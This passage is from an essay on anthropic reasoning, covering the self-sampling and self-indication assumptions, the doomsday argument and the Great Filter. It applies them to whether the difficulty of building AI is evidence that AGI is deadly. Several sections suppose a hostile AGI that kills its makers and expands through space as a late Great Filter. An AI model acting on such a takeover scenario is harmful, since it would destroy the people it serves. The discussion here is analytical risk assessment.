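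For illustration, suppose purpose has a 10 per cent probability whether there is one universe or many, and life by chance is too rare to matter. Suppose also that a purpose would make our universe fit for life with a probability of 0.9 if it is the only one and 0.3 if it is one of many. The overall probabilities that our universe is fit for life are then 0.09 and 0.03, so its fitness for life favours a single universe by 3 to 1. Boyce and Swenson acknowledge that the result can reverse for someone who thinks a multiverse would itself be strong evidence of purpose.

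A simulator might have a purpose of the same kind, such as watching AI arrive slowly in at least one world. It would have to make AI hard to build if it ran only one world, but would have less need to make it hard in ours if it ran hundreds.

### Many worlds believed on other grounds

Now let there be a hundred worlds for certain, with AI hard in twenty of them. The answer depends on how we describe the evidence:

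| Evidence | Probability if AGI is dangerous | Probability if AGI is safe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This world has people and no AGI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Some world has people and no AGI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random person alive at year eighty sees no AGI | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |

A supporter of the argument for danger has to use the bottom row, which describes survival generally ("somebody survives somewhere") but the lack of AGI specifically ("*I* see none"). Using the same kind of description for both facts, whether general or specific, gives even odds. Belief in many worlds is therefore not enough to rescue the argument, which also needs a rule that makes each of us a random survivor. SSA supplies that rule if the reference class contains only people at our date.

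Bradley's and Landsman's urn examples differ in the same way. If we would have existed in whichever worlds still had people, our survival was never in doubt, and only what we see can be evidence. If we belong to this world, we might not have been here, so our survival can be evidence too. Friederich's planet example is not persuasive here, because once astronomers had found other planets, nobody needed to settle the philosophical dispute. People who fully agree about the hundred worlds can still disagree about whether the chance that AGI is deadly is 50 or 83 per cent.

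It would also be a mistake to count the difficulty of building AI twice, first as evidence for many worlds and then, through them, as new evidence of danger. The philosopher Cory Juhl has warned of similar double counting in arguments about fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning as old evidence, double-counting, and the multiverse* (Friederich, 2019) examines whether anyone can combine fine-tuning with independent evidence for other universes without double counting.

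Experts are still divided, and Saad argues in *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* that the division itself matters. In Saad's example, a coin decides whether one or two people each roll a pair of dice. A second coin decides whether you wake only if one particular roller gets a double six, or if anybody does. Waking is evidence for two rollers under the second rule, but it tells you nothing about the number of rollers under the first. Since you don't know which rule applied, waking favours two rollers by about 1.5 to 1. We likewise can't be certain that White's objection succeeds, so Saad concludes that fine-tuning should raise our confidence in other universes at least a little.

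Supporters of the argument for danger could use this reasoning. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that survival is background knowledge rather than evidence, and weights the two answers accordingly, gets about 53 per cent for danger instead of 50. But uncertainty about the method helps their case only if no plausible method points the other way, and a small chance of being wrong about the philosophy shifts the estimate only slightly.

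### How likely was it that you would exist?

To count our survival as evidence, we have to give it a probability, even though we have always known about it. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades about a slow drift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Since the drift was already certain, it had a probability of 1 on every hypothesis. Applied strictly, Bayes' rule would make it useless as evidence for relativity, though nobody thinks it is. The usual remedy is to ask how probable the drift would have been to someone who did not yet know about it.

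That remedy is harder to apply when the fact in question is that you exist. Isaacs and colleagues use starting probabilities that are neutral even about whether there is life, and stress that these can't be opinions anyone once held. Boyce and Swenson say that the background information must leave out even the fact that there are conscious beings, and admit that it is controversial whether such probabilities are available. Friederich thinks it is extremely difficult to choose reasonable probabilities for a hypothetical person who doesn't know that any universe permits life.

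Some good reasoning avoids the problem by treating our existence as background knowledge. The physicist Paul Dirac noticed that the age of the universe, in atomic units, is about 10<sup>40</sup>, roughly the same as the ratio between the electric and gravitational forces in an atom. He proposed that gravity weakens over time, which would keep the two numbers close. Robert Dicke answered that ordinary physics can explain the match, because observers need stars like the Sun, and such stars exist only in the period when the numbers are roughly equal. Friederich points out that Dicke takes life as given, whereas the usual argument from fine-tuning to a multiverse treats life as what needs explaining.

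Dicke's method is reliable when the rival theories make the existence of observers about equally probable, because counting that existence as evidence would then make no real difference. In the two-difficulty model the probabilities differ, so treating our survival as background knowledge discards the evidence it gives for safety.

For AI, somebody really was in the required position. An engineer in 1945 knew that people existed, but not whether AGI would be hard. Suppose she writes a letter for her descendants to open eighty years later: "Whether AGI is deadly or safe, there is a 20 per cent chance that you will read this and have no AGI. If that happens, you should still give even odds that AGI is deadly." If engineers in a hundred worlds write this letter, people without AGI will open it in twenty of them, whether AGI is deadly or safe.

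Anyone who treats survival as background has to tell the letter's readers to go against it, even though it described their evidence exactly. A defender of this view could reply that the engineer knew which world she was in before the danger came, whereas people born later are already among the survivors when they work out which world they are in, but this reply makes the grandson's date of birth important again.

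Those who count survival as evidence must accept some uncomfortable claims too. They must say that we might not have been here, and assign that outcome a probability, although nobody could ever have observed it. If there are many worlds, they must also treat our being in this one as evidence, even if its inhabitants could not tell it apart from nineteen others.

To make the disagreement concrete, suppose that in every world with people but no AGI at year eighty, one person may pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI is deadly. Someone who puts the odds of that at 5 to 1 should buy. If AGI is deadly, twenty buyers gain 30 cents each, for a total of 6 dollars. If it is safe, twenty buyers lose 70 cents each, for a total of 14 dollars. If the two cases start out equally likely, the buyers as a group expect to lose money, which is a reason to agree with the letter. A supporter of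 5 to 1 can answer that we should average over everyone in the reference class, taking one person per world. The safe case then has a hundred people, of whom eighty have AGI and can't buy, so the average loss is 14 cents. The average gain if AGI is deadly is 30 cents, so by this measure the ticket is worth buying.

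## Which observers to count

The two ways of valuing the 70-cent ticket used the same hundred worlds and the same buyers, and differed only in whom they averaged over. Whenever we use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the answer can depend on a choice like this, because we reason as if we were a random member of a reference class and have to choose the class. The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, doesn't require that choice, but it has other problems.

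### Four counts of the same worlds

In the two-difficulty model, AI is hard in twenty worlds out of a hundred. People at our date in those twenty worlds see no AGI, whether AGI is dangerous or safe, so the number of people in our situation is the same on both hypotheses. Under SSA, what matters is how large a share of the reference class they make up. The likelihood ratio in favour of danger is therefore

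size of the class if AGI is safe / size of the class if AGI is dangerous

A class containing only people alive at year eighty covers 100 worlds if AGI is safe and 20 if it is dangerous, which gives the familiar ratio of 5.

If the class contains everyone born so far, most of its members died before anyone could have built a computer, and they lived in the easy worlds as well as the hard ones. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research group, has estimated how many there were. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives 107.9 billion births up to 1950 and 117.0 billion up to 2022, so about 9 billion came in between. If AGI is safe, every world has had all 117 billion. If it is dangerous, every world has had the first 108 billion, but only a fifth of them have had the last 9 billion. The ratio is

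117 / (108 + 0.2 × 9) = 117 / 109.8 ≈ 1.07

PRB calls its method "semi-scientific" because there are no population data for more than 99 per cent of the human past. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because the ratio would be 1.03 even if twice as many people had lived before 1950.

The class could also include people who have not yet been born. Suppose that if AGI is safe, ten times as many people will live in the future as have lived so far, for a total of 1,287 billion per world. If AGI is dangerous, the average stays at about 109.8 billion, ignoring anyone born between now and the arrival of AGI in the hard worlds. The ratio is then 11.7.

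Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, describe SSA as being about proportions and SIA as being about absolute numbers. SIA compares how many people are in our situation under each hypothesis. That number is 20 × 9 billion under both, so the ratio is 1.

| Rule | People counted if AGI is dangerous | People counted if AGI is safe | Likelihood ratio for danger | Probability of danger, from even odds |
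|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, people alive at our date | 20 worlds' populations | 100 worlds' populations | 5 | 83% |
| SSA, everyone born so far | 10,980 billion | 11,700 billion | 1.07 | 52% |
| SSA, everyone who will ever live | 10,980 billion | 128,700 billion | 11.7 | 92% |
| SIA, people in our situation | 180 billion | 180 billion | 1 | 50% |

Many other classes are possible. By PRB's figures, 3.4 billion people were born between 1900 and 1950, so a class that starts in 1900 gives a ratio of 2.4. Nothing about AI makes either year a better starting point.

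A supporter of the 5-to-1 result needs a reason to leave out medieval farmers other than our knowing that we are not medieval farmers. We also know that we did not grow up with AGI, yet the argument has to include people who did, because they make our observation surprising if AGI is safe. If we removed everyone we know we are not, the class would contain only people at our date without AGI. All of them see what we see, so the ratio would be 1.

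### The doomsday argument

The ratio of 11.7 is the product of 1.07 and 11. The factor of 11 is 1,287 divided by 117, and it would be the same if AI were hard in every world. A person born in 1900 who had never heard of a computer could get the same 11.7 from the same rule. Almost all of the ratio comes from the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and John Leslie developed.

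Bostrom (2001) gives a worked example in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose that there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and that after considering risks such as asteroids and wars, you give the smaller total a probability of only 5 per cent. If you are a random human, your chance of having your place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. This likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability of the smaller total from 5 to 98 per cent.

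Many people first object that future humans do not exist yet, so nobody could have been one of them. Leslie answered with a story that Pereira quotes. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the earlier century, three people win and five thousand lose, so you should bet on the later one, even though its people might not be alive yet. The story is persuasive about someone who doesn't know the date, but the doomsday argument needs us to treat ourselves as random humans even though we do know it.

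Another reply is to adopt SIA. The larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,000. Your early place in the order then divides them by 1,000, which returns you to 5 per cent. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, trace this reply to Dennis Dieks and credit Kopf and colleagues with first showing that the two factors cancel exactly. They reject SIA and answer the doomsday argument by questioning the reference class. On their view, the right class can depend on what you know at the time and need not contain every human who will ever live. The doomsday argument is then inconclusive, because it relies on assumptions that a reasonable person may reject.

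Even someone who accepts the doomsday argument can learn little about AGI from it. The argument supports a small total population, whatever the cause. If people survived AGI but had so few children that only another 117 billion were ever born, the ratio of 11.7 would fall to 2.1. If they settled the galaxy and a million times as many people lived, it would rise to about a million. The ratio depends far more on a guess about birth rates after AGI than on anything about computers.

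### If machines are observers too

So far only humans have counted. If an AGI is conscious, though, a world in which it killed everyone still has observers in it.

Suppose that every AGI, deadly or safe, leads to ten conscious machines for each person who would live alongside them if AGI were safe. At year eighty, the 80 easy worlds then contain as many machines as 800 worlds have people. Measured in world populations, the class of observers at our date is 20 + 800 = 820 if AGI is dangerous and 100 + 800 = 900 if it is safe. Counting the machines therefore lowers the ratio from 5 to 1.10. The ratio falls to 1.04 if the class is everyone who has lived so far, and to 1.10 if it is everyone who will ever live. SIA still gives 1, because the machines are not in our situation.

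The result can also reverse, depending on which AGIs are conscious. If deadly AGIs multiply and are conscious, while safe ones are unconscious tools, the reference class at our date is 820 if AGI is dangerous and 100 if it is safe, which favours safety by 8.2 to 1. If only the safe ones are conscious, the result favours danger by 45 to 1. So a follower of SSA needs a theory of machine consciousness before using the difficulty of AI as evidence.

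Pereira uses machine observers to argue that superintelligent AI will probably never exist. If we are random conscious beings, it is odd that we are human, since animals vastly outnumber us. To explain this, Pereira samples moments of experience and weights each one by the size of the mind that has it, so a human counts for much more than a mouse. But a superintelligence would then count for much more than a human. If we build one, we or it will probably build many, and together they would have nearly all the experience there ever is. It would be very surprising to find ourselves human in such a history, so we should think it less likely that we are in one.

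Pereira considers two ways to avoid the argument's conclusion. Future computers might mostly run simulated humans instead of superintelligent minds, or digital machines might not be conscious at all, as the philosopher John Searle argued. Pereira finds neither persuasive, and adds that the argument doesn't identify any particular obstacle to superintelligence. We might destroy ourselves first, or superintelligence might be much harder to build than people imagine. The argument is therefore a poor guide to whether AGI is deadly. It counts against any future full of conscious machines, including one where they get on well with us.

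*The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* acknowledges that prehistoric humans could have used the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that modern civilization was unlikely. The commenter who compared universes with and without conscious AGI thought it wildly overconfident for humans to be almost sure that they live in the one without it. If both universes exist, half of the humans who reason this way are wrong. Someone answered that if we count every observer, not just humans, only one in 10<sup>39</sup> is wrong. Both figures are correct and differ only in which observers they include.

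### What each rule costs

SSA has good arguments behind it. Bostrom imagines a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells that are blue on the outside and ten in cells that are red. A prisoner who can't see the outside should surely be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell, even if the cells weren't assigned by lottery. Cosmologists seem to need a similar principle. In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made by somebody, including mistaken ones, so the fact that somebody made a particular observation can't test any theory. It helps to ask what share of observers would make that observation under each theory.

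But the same principle has absurd consequences when the class includes future people. In one of Bostrom's examples, Adam and Eve are the only humans, and they know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants. On ordinary evidence, the chance of pregnancy is one half. Under SSA, they can put it below one in a billion, because if she did have a child, they would be very unlikely to find themselves the first two people out of billions. By the same reasoning, if they firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, Adam can confidently expect a deer. Bostrom argues that SSA avoids the worst of this, because Adam can have reason to expect a deer without having any power to summon one, but the expectation is still strange.

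The standard objection to SIA also comes from Bostrom, in a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the fundamental laws down to two theories. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion, and the evidence so far favours neither. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

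Ken Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally plausible beforehand, but suggests that they might not be. If a stranger offers to repay your dollar with ten tomorrow, you refuse, and you still refuse if the offer is ten million. So you must think a promise less likely to be kept the larger it is, and perhaps we should likewise consider larger universes less likely beforehand. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such prejudice against large universes. They also change the story so that both universes are the same size but one has a trillion times more observers. The physicists run the experiment, and the philosopher bets $10,000 to win $1,000 and loses. The experiment has a one in a million chance of being misleading, but the philosopher started with odds of a trillion to one, so remains almost certain and takes the same bet again.

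Defenders of SIA say that rival assumptions lead to equally extreme confidence. In the coin-toss example, if tails filled a trillion rooms instead of ten, a follower of SSA who saw that they were in room 1 would put the odds at a trillion to one that the coin had landed heads. *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* makes this point with a sleeper whom an experimenter may wake a huge number of times, depending on a coin toss. She has to be very sure how the coin fell either before or after she learns that this is her first waking. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* goes further and argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument. Shulman, who is more neutral, says that SIA "requires much counterintuitive bullet-biting".

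For AI, SIA's ratio of 1 is also less secure than it looks, because it assumes that both hypotheses contain equally many people in our situation, and simulations could change that. If the people of the hundred safe worlds ran 180 convincing simulations between them of a world like ours at our date, there would be 200 such populations instead of 20, and SIA would favour safety by 10 to 1. With millions of simulations, it would favour safety overwhelmingly, unless deadly AGIs ran as many. A follower of SIA who thinks simulations are possible can therefore become nearly certain that we live in one, for much the same reason that the philosopher is certain about the larger universe.

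### Does SIA put a catastrophe ahead of us?

SIA removes the ordinary doomsday argument, but in 2010 Katja Grace found that it supports another. We see no sign of any civilization that has spread across space. So between dead matter and a civilization that fills its galaxy, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. The economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle the Great Filter. It may be an early step that we have already passed, such as the origin of life, or a late one that is still ahead of us.

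In *SIA doomsday*, Grace compares three equally likely worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development. We are at the middle stage. In every world, exactly one planet reaches the last stage, but the filter is in a different place:

| Position of the filter | Planets at the first stage | Planets at our stage | Planets at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
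| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The worlds contain 3, 5 and 7 inhabited stages, so SIA gives them odds of 3:5:7. Once we learn we are at the middle stage, the odds become 1:1:3, and the probability that the filter is still ahead rises from one third to 60 per cent. With realistic numbers of planets, it would be far higher. The ordinary doomsday argument compares a short and a long future for one civilization, which has the same number of people at our stage either way. Here the number of civilizations at our stage varies, and SIA favours worlds with many of them. If many civilizations reach our stage but none spreads visibly through space, something must stop them later.

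In *Very Bad News*, Hanson, who had relied on SIA to block the doomsday argument, says that Grace's result drastically increased his estimate of existential risk. Grace later reported in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that SSA also points to larger filters ahead, as does a rule that uses only the fact that somebody has exactly our memories and observations. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepted the argument at first but later withdrew his support. His *SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and what we can infer about a filter from an empty sky depends on how long civilizations have had to fill it.

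Deadly AGI is one proposed late filter. Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that superintelligent AI typically ends civilizations within 200 years, before they can settle securely on several planets. But the AI would still exist after its makers were gone. If it could destroy them, it could probably also spread through space, and Hanson pointed out that we should then see it. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concludes that the more confident we are that the filter is ahead, the less likely it is that expanding, hostile AI is what usually destroys civilizations like ours.

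Commenters looked for ways around this. An AI expanding at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would cross the whole galaxy only about a hundred years behind its first light, so hardly anyone would have time to see it coming. Another commenter answered that such AIs would have taken most of the good planets long ago, so most civilizations with an empty sky would have arisen much earlier in the history of the universe than ours did. A deadly AI might also not try to expand. But a filter has to stop nearly everyone, so this would work only if nearly all deadly AIs stayed where they were.

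Armstrong connects the Great Filter to the difficulty of AI in the post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. If an AI could easily colonize the universe, the filter has to come before anyone builds one. If AI is easy, we are already close to building one, so the filter must be behind us. There is much time left for a filter between our stage and AGI only if AI is hard. On this argument, hard AI is slightly bad news, but the danger is a nuclear war or a plague before AGI, not AGI itself.

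### Choosing actions instead of probabilities

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes looking for the right action rather than the right probability. The theory uses only the probabilities an outsider would give, what the person choosing cares about, and the fact that other people in the same position will choose the same way.

It explains why the ticket that pays a dollar if AGI is deadly seemed both a good and a bad buy. An outsider gives a probability of one half to AGI being dangerous. Someone in one of the twenty hard worlds knows that buyers in the other nineteen reason the same way, so they are choosing between twenty purchases and none. A person who wants to maximize everyone's total winnings should pay up to 50 cents. A person who wants to maximize average winnings among people alive at year eighty should pay up to 83 cents, because gains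 are averaged over twenty worlds if AGI is dangerous, while losses are averaged over a hundred if it is safe. If the average is over everyone born so far, the limit is 52 cents. These prices match the probabilities in the table of results, although all three people agree about the facts. Armstrong therefore links the choice of a reference class to whom the person cares about.

How selfish people bet depends on whom they identify with. If I identify with one particular body, I have to allow for the worlds where that body never existed, so I bet as a follower of SIA would. If I identify with whoever turns out to be in my position, I bet as a follower of SSA would. This is the same distinction as the one between "this world has survivors" and "somebody survives somewhere".

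Armstrong treats the older puzzles in the same way. A presumptuous philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings will bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, but only because an enormous number of philosophers win together if the bet is right. One who cares only about personal winnings, and identifies with whoever is in that position, will bet at even odds. For the doomsday argument, Armstrong imagines two coupons. One pays a pound if humanity survives to become very numerous, and the other pays a pound on an unrelated event with the same probability. Suppose that probability is one half and the two possible populations are Bostrom's 200 billion and 200 trillion. Someone who cares about average wealth should then value the unrelated coupon about 500 times as highly, because it can pay out when the population is small and a pound adds far more to the average. This person still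 gives survival an even chance, though the choice looks like a fear of doom.

The theory works best for exact copies, who can be sure of choosing alike. For people who differ, Armstrong relies on a shared, self-fulfilling belief that they will all decide the same way. They must also agree on how to divide what they gain, and the theory does not specify how. It gives no answer to someone who only wants to know whether AGI is deadly, because Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for such questions.

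It does help with deciding what to do. Suppose that the people in each world without AGI can pay for a precaution that would stop a deadly AGI from killing everyone. This policy saves twenty worlds if AGI is deadly and wastes twenty worlds' money if AGI is safe. Someone who wants as many people as possible to live should weigh those outcomes at even odds, as the engineer advised in the 1945 letter. At those odds, the precaution is already worth a great deal of money.

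## How hard AI has turned out to be, and compared with what

The result of 5 to 1 in favour of danger relies on an invented number. It assumes that AI is hard to build in only one world in five, and we have seen just one world. To choose h properly, we would need to know how probable hard AI was before anyone tried to build it. The choice matters a great deal to people who take their survival as given and compare themselves only with others at our date:

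| Share of worlds where AI is hard (h) | Likelihood ratio for danger | Probability of danger, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 56% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 53% | 11% |

Someone who is unsure about h should use its average. The ratio is then 1 divided by that average, provided AI is hard in at least some worlds. For example, if they think every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the ratio is 2.

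### Was hard AI a surprise?

A sceptic would say there is no coincidence to explain, because ambitious technologies usually take a long time. George Cayley sketched an aeroplane with fixed wings in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903. The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, but it looks like an exception. If four in five such technologies take many decades, h is 0.8 and the ratio is only 1.25.

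It is not obvious which technologies are of this kind, though. AGI is also software, and programmers had written compilers and chess programs within about fifteen years of the first computers. Choosing a list of similar technologies is a lot like choosing a reference class. Neither list is a random sample of how difficult AGI might have been, and nobody has such a sample.

We can at least compare the difficulty of AI with what people expected beforehand. In 1950 Alan Turing guessed that in about fifty years a computer could fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Even Simon's forecast, which is often quoted as an example of wild optimism, put AGI forty years after the first computers. Neither man would have been surprised that AI wasn't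 easy.

More recent experts have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

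The best-known attempt to estimate AGI's difficulty was also too high. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive by combining five guesses about how much computation it would need, some based on the human brain, with the rate at which computing was growing. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that most of Cotra's assumptions held up well, but that the date now looks about twenty years too late.

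If experts could be this wrong about AGI when it was only a few years or decades away, nobody can have known in 1945 how hard it would be. This supports the sceptic, because an argument that relies on h being 0.2 requires knowledge that nobody has. But it also means that we shouldn't confidently set h at 0.95. Our ignorance is a reason to put the average h somewhere in the middle, which gives a ratio of about 2.

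### How close is AGI to being barely possible?

The argument that computing limits point to a simulation works only if those limits are close to what AGI needs. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* takes its figure for the human brain from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Kurzweil thought this might be too high, but it is within the range of estimates that Gwern collected, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>.

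The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the data centre could match about 75,000 brains, using Kurzweil's figure for the brain's computing power.

Physics allows far more than this. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E can perform at most

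2E / (πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Seth Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer that somehow puts all the energy in its mass to work, and got about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup>. Nobody could build this machine, which would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, but no computer of that mass could be faster.

| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Commodore 64 home computer (1982) | 2.5 × 10<sup>4</sup> |
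| Cray-1 supercomputer (1975) | 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Human brain | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Largest known AI data centre (2026) | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Bostrom's planet-sized computer | 10<sup>42</sup> |
| One kilogram at the quantum speed limit | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> |

A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so it runs some 34 powers of ten below the physical limit for its mass.

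Training an AI takes a lot of computation, but not an astronomical amount. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If Kurzweil's figure is right, a brain performs about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in thirty years, so the run used about as much computation as 26 people do in growing up and learning a profession. The comparison is rough, because an operation on a chip is not the same as a signal between neurons.

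Some of the best models used less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about five of those thirty-year lives. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026) pointed out that "most" could exclude the company's strongest models, and thought 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> was possible for one of them.

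AGI would be barely possible if chips had stopped improving at the level of a late-1990s desktop computer, which was about as fast as a Cray-1. Engineers would need 125 million of these computers to match one brain at Kurzweil's figure, and a rich civilization might build such a system once. With actual chips, in about two years we can build a data centre that matches thousands of brains.

A believer in the coincidence could answer that brains do far more computation than these estimates allow, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 75,000 for our largest data centre to match even one person, and the physical limit would still be very far off. The estimate could just as well be much too high for this purpose, since an AGI might need less computation than a brain. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* mentions a guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk,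 that a human programmer could write a human-level AGI for a home computer from 1995. If he is right, our computers have been powerful enough for three decades.

### Physical limits

The argument for danger depends on there being possible worlds where AI is easier or harder to build. Limits on computing come from physics, engineering and mathematics, and some of these could more easily have been different than others.

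Besides the limit on speed, physics sets a limit on energy. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. An H100 uses roughly 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, which is more than 200 million times as much. Even if every operation has to erase a thousand bits, engineers could in principle make chips 200,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. And the limit applies only to erasing, so a computer that erased less could do better still.

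These limits might be different in a universe with other laws or constants, but they didn't delay AI in ours, because computers have never come near them. If Landauer's limit alone had been a thousand times stricter, the history of computing would have been much the same. The physical constants that determine how large atoms are and which materials can switch a current matter more. Nobody has worked out how many possible universes would have made AI easy.

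*A Computational Anthropic Principle* (Sivanandam, 2010) considers how computing might vary across a multiverse. It proposes that observers are more likely to exist where harder calculations are possible, which sounds like the opposite of the argument for danger. Observers, and physicists in particular, have to compute, so the amount of computing a universe allows can serve as a proxy for the number of observers it contains.

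The calculation uses the cosmological constant, Λ, which is the energy density of empty space. If Λ is positive, space expands ever faster, and an observer can never see beyond a certain horizon. The distance to this horizon is proportional to 1/√Λ, so its area is proportional to 1/Λ. The area limits how much information the region inside can hold. In our universe, the limit is about 10<sup>122</sup> bits. Because erasing a bit also produces entropy, an observer can use each bit at most twice. The total amount of computing is therefore proportional to 1/Λ, and Sivanandam assumes that the number of observers is too.

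Combined with the two-difficulty model, this could strengthen the argument for danger. Suppose that worlds where AI is easy allow ten times as much computing and so contain ten times as many people. If AGI is safe, the 80 easy worlds have as many people as 800 hard ones, so only 20 in every 820 people see no AGI. If AGI is deadly, everyone alive at our date sees none. The likelihood ratio therefore rises from 5 to 41.

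However, Λ has almost nothing to do with whether a programmer could build an AGI in 1960. A universe with a hundredth of our universe's capacity could still hold 10<sup>120</sup> bits. Easy and hard worlds would therefore have about the same cosmic capacity, and the ratio would stay at 5.

Sivanandam's proposal fits better with the size of our computing limits. If observers are most common where computing is plentiful, we should expect to find far more of it than we need, even if no one arranged it. But the proposal is only a sketch. It leaves out universes where Λ is zero, although these seem to allow unlimited computing, and Sivanandam admits that the result is no better than one based on entropy alone.

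### Engineering limits

Physics limits how small transistors can get, because atoms have a fixed size, but how quickly people learn to shrink them depends on money, wars and luck. The chip in a Commodore 64 needed features roughly 10 micrometres across. By the time desktop computers had caught up with the Cray-1, features were about 0.35 micrometres across, and some 800 times as many transistors fitted in the same area.

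The Commodore was roughly as fast as a large scientific computer of the late 1950s. Getting from that speed to Kurzweil's figure for the brain takes about forty doublings. Supercomputers passed that figure around 2013, so speed doubled about every sixteen months. If engineers had worked twice as fast, it would still have taken them 27 years. To finish within five years, they would have had to double computer speed every six or seven weeks.

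If AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, AI is hard in nearly every world that has our physics. A different history could have moved its arrival by decades, but could hardly have brought it forward to 1960. In that case, h is close to 1 and the argument for danger gives almost no evidence, even if we accept its rules. The argument works only if we consider worlds with very different physics, or if AGI can be built with very little computing.

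Engineering still affects the pace of AI development. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 2025 would have needed at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time and needed many of them to serve its users. Such a shortage can delay a model by a year or two, and a larger budget can fix it.

### Mathematical limits

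With unlimited computing, building AGI would be easy. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which works like this:

1. It lists every program that could be producing what it observes.
2. It gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. It discards the programs that disagree with anything it has seen.
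4. It works out what would follow from each possible plan under the remaining programs, and takes the next action in the plan with the highest expected reward.

AIXI learns to predict any world that a computer could simulate, and its definition fits on a page. Someone would still have to specify the reward, and the definition assumes that AIXI is outside the world it acts on. But nearly everything that makes AI difficult in practice, such as learning from little data and planning ahead, reduces to searching through a list.

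No computer can run AIXI, because its list of programs is infinite and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Even if the list were shortened and checking each program erased only one bit, the 10<sup>122</sup> bits in our universe would run out by the time the programs were about 400 bits long, or roughly 50 characters of text.

If AGI is deadly and some universes have unlimited computing, people there may not survive long after they think of AIXI. Survivors could conclude that their computing is limited, but not that the limit is close to what AGI needs, because any finite limit rules out AIXI.

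AI is therefore hard because we need a method that uses a practical amount of computing to do roughly what AIXI does. Mathematics determines how good such a method can be, so the limit is the same in every world.

The argument for danger depends heavily on whether mathematics alone decides how hard AI is. Suppose it does, and that we start with a 20 per cent chance that AI is hard everywhere and an 80 per cent chance that it is easy everywhere. If AI is easy and deadly, nobody in any world is alive at year eighty. Having many worlds no longer guarantees that somebody survives, so the argument's supporter loses the reason for ignoring survival. The probability that there are people without AGI at year eighty is 20 per cent whether AGI is deadly or safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

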